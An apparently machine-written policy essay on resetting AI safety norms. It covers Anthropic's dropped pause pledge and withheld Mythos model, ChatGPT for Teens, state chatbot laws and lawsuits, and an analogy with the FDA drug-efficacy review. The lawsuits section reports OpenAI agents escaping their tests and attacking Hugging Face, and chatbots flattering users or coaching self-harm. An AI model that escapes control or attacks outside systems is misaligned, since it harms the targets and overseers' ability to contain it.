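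Anthropic (2026) removed that commitment in Version 3.0, announced on 24 February. The company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

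That is a good argument against pausing alone, but we can't infer from it which game the companies are playing, because a lone strict company gets a payoff of 1 in both. Whether a joint pause would hold depends on what Anthropic's rivals would do if everyone else had already stopped. A company could avoid the danger of going first by promising to pause only if others do. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as well as sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review.

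The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. The pledge had lasted 29 months, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Its effect on the law may be more durable. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so legislators can adopt a rule even after the company that first wrote it has abandoned it.

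### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, not long after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back a finished model without waiting for its rivals. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company considered the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

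InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision unusual. Anthropic gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose twelve members included Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Google Cloud offered the model to selected customers as a "Private Preview". The "preview" label limited who could use the model, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

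Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to make models of that class widely available once it could do so safely. By September it was selling one, having replaced a restriction on the whole model with a restriction on its most dangerous uses. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which declined high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or handed them to another model, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

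A company in a fierce race can hold back a product when it thinks the danger is serious enough. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, which suggests that Anthropic's rivals did not simply rush to offer what Anthropic had held back. This fits the second game slightly better than the first, although both companies may just have been responding to the same danger.

Companies probably won't show similar restraint over medical advice. A hacking tool threatens banks and software companies, which are large customers and quick to notice an attack, whereas a wrong dose harms one person at a time. Anthropic also kept some customers while it waited, and the restriction advertised how powerful its model was.

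### A ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI changed its rules for a much larger group of ordinary users on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it announced that it would automatically place people in a more protected version of ChatGPT if they gave their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimated that they were under 18. The change was probably not entirely voluntary, since Florida had sued the company in June.

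*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the teen version restricts content about suicide and self-harm and blocks romantic or sexual chat. OpenAI also said it had prevented the chatbot from implying that it was conscious or had feelings for the user. Parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but only if both parent and teenager opt in. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company wanted the product to be safe even without those controls. Character.AI had gone further by ending open-ended chat for under-18s.

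Common Sense Media's research arm had, conveniently, tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for several reasons:

- Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.
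- ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.
- It fell below the institute's 95 per cent pass mark on three of the five most severe harms.
- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

According to AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have taken place before its parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. This could explain the missing alerts on new accounts. It is less convincing for the findings on crisis referrals, which should not depend on a parent's settings, and the institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode. OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media, so the harsh rating is unlikely to be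 a favour to the company, though an advocacy group may have its own reasons to be severe.

The most serious problem with resetting the norms by age group is the failure to move users who say they are 13 into the protected version. That version can't protect a child whom the company treats as an adult, and a child who wants the adult version can get it by typing a different birthday. Stricter age checks would catch more of these children, but they would also require many adults to submit an identity document or a face scan.

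### State laws

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a published procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

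SB 243 legally requires more of the notices that the early launches relied on in 2022, although a simple statement that a chatbot was AI had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. The law's suicide procedure is more promising because it governs what the chatbot does. From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give outsiders figures that the companies have mostly kept private.

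Other states followed quickly. JCOTS reports that legislators in more than 30 states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and that 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors. That emphasis partly reflects an earlier White House order, which discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety. As a result, an adult in a delusional spiral may get less protection, even though JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults too.

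JCOTS supports legislation largely because of what happened with social media. It judges that companies' voluntary commitments did little to reduce harm there and that a lack of public data delayed any response. It admits that scientists have little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population, so it recommends that legislators review each law's effects after passing it. That is sensible, since a law based on a wrong guess could become another norm that stays in place after the reason for it no longer holds.

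A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but not to communicate therapeutically with patients without human review. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society call this an important step, but note that most people don't encounter AI in a clinic. Some therapy services stopped accepting users in Illinois, but people there can still describe the same troubles to ChatGPT.

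In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they limit that harm. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with sensitive conversations. Such an inquiry cannot by itself make a company change its product, but it can reveal what the company knew and when, which largely determines whether an error was avoidable.

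### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, also named Sam Altman as a defendant. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the company put speed ahead of safety, ignored internal and external warnings, and told users that a dangerous product was safe. Florida wants damages and an end to those practices. The state's prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

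Eight more states, including Arizona, Idaho and Kansas, sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking its safety tests were adequate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. All the incidents in the suits may predate the teen version, but the states say it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous.

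California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the agents that escaped from the company's tests in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

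So far these are allegations. If California wins, the court order is likely to matter more than the penalties, because an order can last for years and only lasting pressure works in the first game. The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack counted separately, they would come to $44 million.

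The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. Courts can give voluntary promises force by holding companies to them, but this can also lead companies to promise less, since a company that never published a monitoring standard could not be accused of breaking it. A legal minimum for all companies would remove most of the advantage of not publishing a standard.

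Meta's experience shows how pressure on one company can spread. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media and accepted stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. It promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI now also wants industry-wide standards, and both it and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill that Congress has not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

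A company that has to be strict gains in both games if its rivals must be strict too, so this support is probably sincere. But it doesn't show that the companies would stay strict without a law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has warned against giving Congress sole authority over AI, given its record of gridlock. He is building up a permanent AI oversight programme in his office, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

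### The review of drugs already on sale

The United States has reset the standard for an entire industry's existing products before. From 1938, drug makers had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The amendments required makers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug did what they claimed. After a two-year grace period, the same standard applied to drugs the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938.

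The FDA could not review thousands of products alone, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of outside experts. Drug makers sent in their evidence, and the panels rated each claimed use on a scale from effective, through probably and possibly effective, to ineffective. By 1969 they had considered about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and found that roughly 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence.

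Acting on the ratings took much longer. By 1984, 22 years after the law, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. About 65 per cent of the products had passed even though most of the original claims had failed, because a drug needed good evidence for only one use. Its maker could drop the other claims from the label or run new studies.

Several makers contested the experts' judgments. Upjohn defended Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that the experts had judged ineffective as a combination, by citing its sales and wide acceptance among doctors. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance were not, on their own, substantial evidence of effectiveness. OpenAI gave too much weight to similar evidence in 2025, when it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o because users in an A/B test liked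 it.

The FDA needed pressure too. Public health groups sued it for moving too slowly, and in 1972 a federal court imposed a timetable. The following year, the Supreme Court held in Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning that the agency could withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker had no adequate evidence. The FDA therefore didn't have to hold a hearing for every product.

The review worked, slowly, because the law put the burden of proof on drug makers and the FDA could take a product off the market. Every maker also faced the same standard, so none had to give up its weaker claims while its rivals kept theirs. The standard has lasted, but because the law behind it has too, we can't tell whether drug makers would have kept to it voluntarily.

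### Where chatbots differ from drugs

AI models can change too quickly to be reviewed the way drugs are, since a drug stays the same while a panel studies it. Google replaced one of its Flash models after three weeks, and at that pace a model would be replaced eight or nine times during a six-month review. A regulator could deal with this by setting a fixed standard and requiring each new version to pass the same kind of test before release. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour tests block a launch applies this idea privately, but without a published pass mark. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often, because developers can train a model to do well on any test they have seen.

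Drug labels also list what the drug is for. The panels judged about four claims for each product, but people ask chatbots about anything. A review of claimed uses alone would miss the other uses, as the FDA's intended-use test does. American doctors can prescribe a drug for uses not on its label, but they are trained and take responsibility for the decision.

Withdrawal is also harder to apply to a general chatbot than to a drug. When the FDA withdrew an ineffective antibiotic, doctors prescribed something else. Withdrawing a chatbot would remove millions of harmless uses along with the dangerous one. When OpenAI withdrew just one model, GPT-4o, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for a time. An order to disable or change only the dangerous use would be more proportionate.

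Controlled trials can work for these products, at least for narrow questions. Companies could run experiments like Bean and colleagues' for each major change in how a product handles emergencies, even if they could not run them for every weekly update.

### What users would lose

Stricter rules can also do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new drug law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half, and that patients had lost more by going without useful treatments than they had gained by avoiding useless ones. His estimate is disputed, partly because new drugs were becoming scarcer in other countries too. But the worry applies well to chatbots, because harm from restrictions is harder to notice than harm from bad advice. Someone harmed by bad advice can sue and appear in the news, while someone who didn't go to hospital because a chatbot wasn't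 allowed to discuss their symptoms will probably never know that the restriction harmed them.

Singh and Garofalo want stronger protections, but they accept that a good-enough reply at 2 a.m. may be one of the few options for people with little access to care. They also count these people among those most endangered by a bad reply. If a company makes its chatbot refuse all talk of suicide after a lawsuit, it may reduce its legal risk but leave the most desperate users with nobody to talk to. Regulators therefore need to measure what happens to people after a refusal, as well as how many dangerous replies a company has prevented.

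Resetting a norm also becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on a product, as happened with Character.AI's young users, and more than a billion people now use ChatGPT. This is a reason to announce changes early and phase them in, as the drug law did with its grace period, but a poor reason to leave a known danger alone, because even more people would come to depend on the product in the meantime.

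### Stricter rules for riskier uses

Regulators could set stricter rules for the uses where mistakes do the most harm, rather than one strict standard for everything a chatbot does. For example, a chatbot's answers about chest pain would have to meet a published limit on missed emergencies, while the norms of 2022 could still apply when it writes limericks.

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) go further in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, proposing to replace much of the general chatbot's role with tools for particular tasks. They argue that ChatGPT's launch made conversation the default form of AI, and that a single fluent answer seems more authoritative than it is and discourages users from comparing sources. A specialised tool is easier to test because its makers know what it is for.

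A specialised tool protects only the people who choose to use it. OpenAI has already offered a separate place for health questions, and most people asked them in the main chat anyway. Singh and Garofalo's proposal deals with this better because its rules would apply to any chatbot, whether or not its maker calls it therapy. When someone shows signs of self-harm or psychosis, the chatbot would have to stop echoing delusions and direct the person to human help. The company would also have to keep records of what the system detected and did, so that independent reviewers could find its failures. JCOTS takes a similar view, having found no meaningful way for policy to separate companion chatbots from general ones that people use for company.

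Rules of this kind depend on recognising the risky conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 700 in every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every million users, a detector that caught 95 per cent of these people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would find 665 people in difficulty and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 15 for each correct one. A false alarm does little damage if the response is a gentler reply and the number of a crisis line, but locking accounts or calling the police would mean mistreating thousands of people who had been wrongly flagged.

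Agents are easier to regulate this way because software can usually detect a payment or a deletion without judging anyone's state of mind. A rule requiring agents to get informed approval before irreversible actions could apply to OpenAI, Meta and a one-person project, and would not need rewriting each time one of them changed its model.
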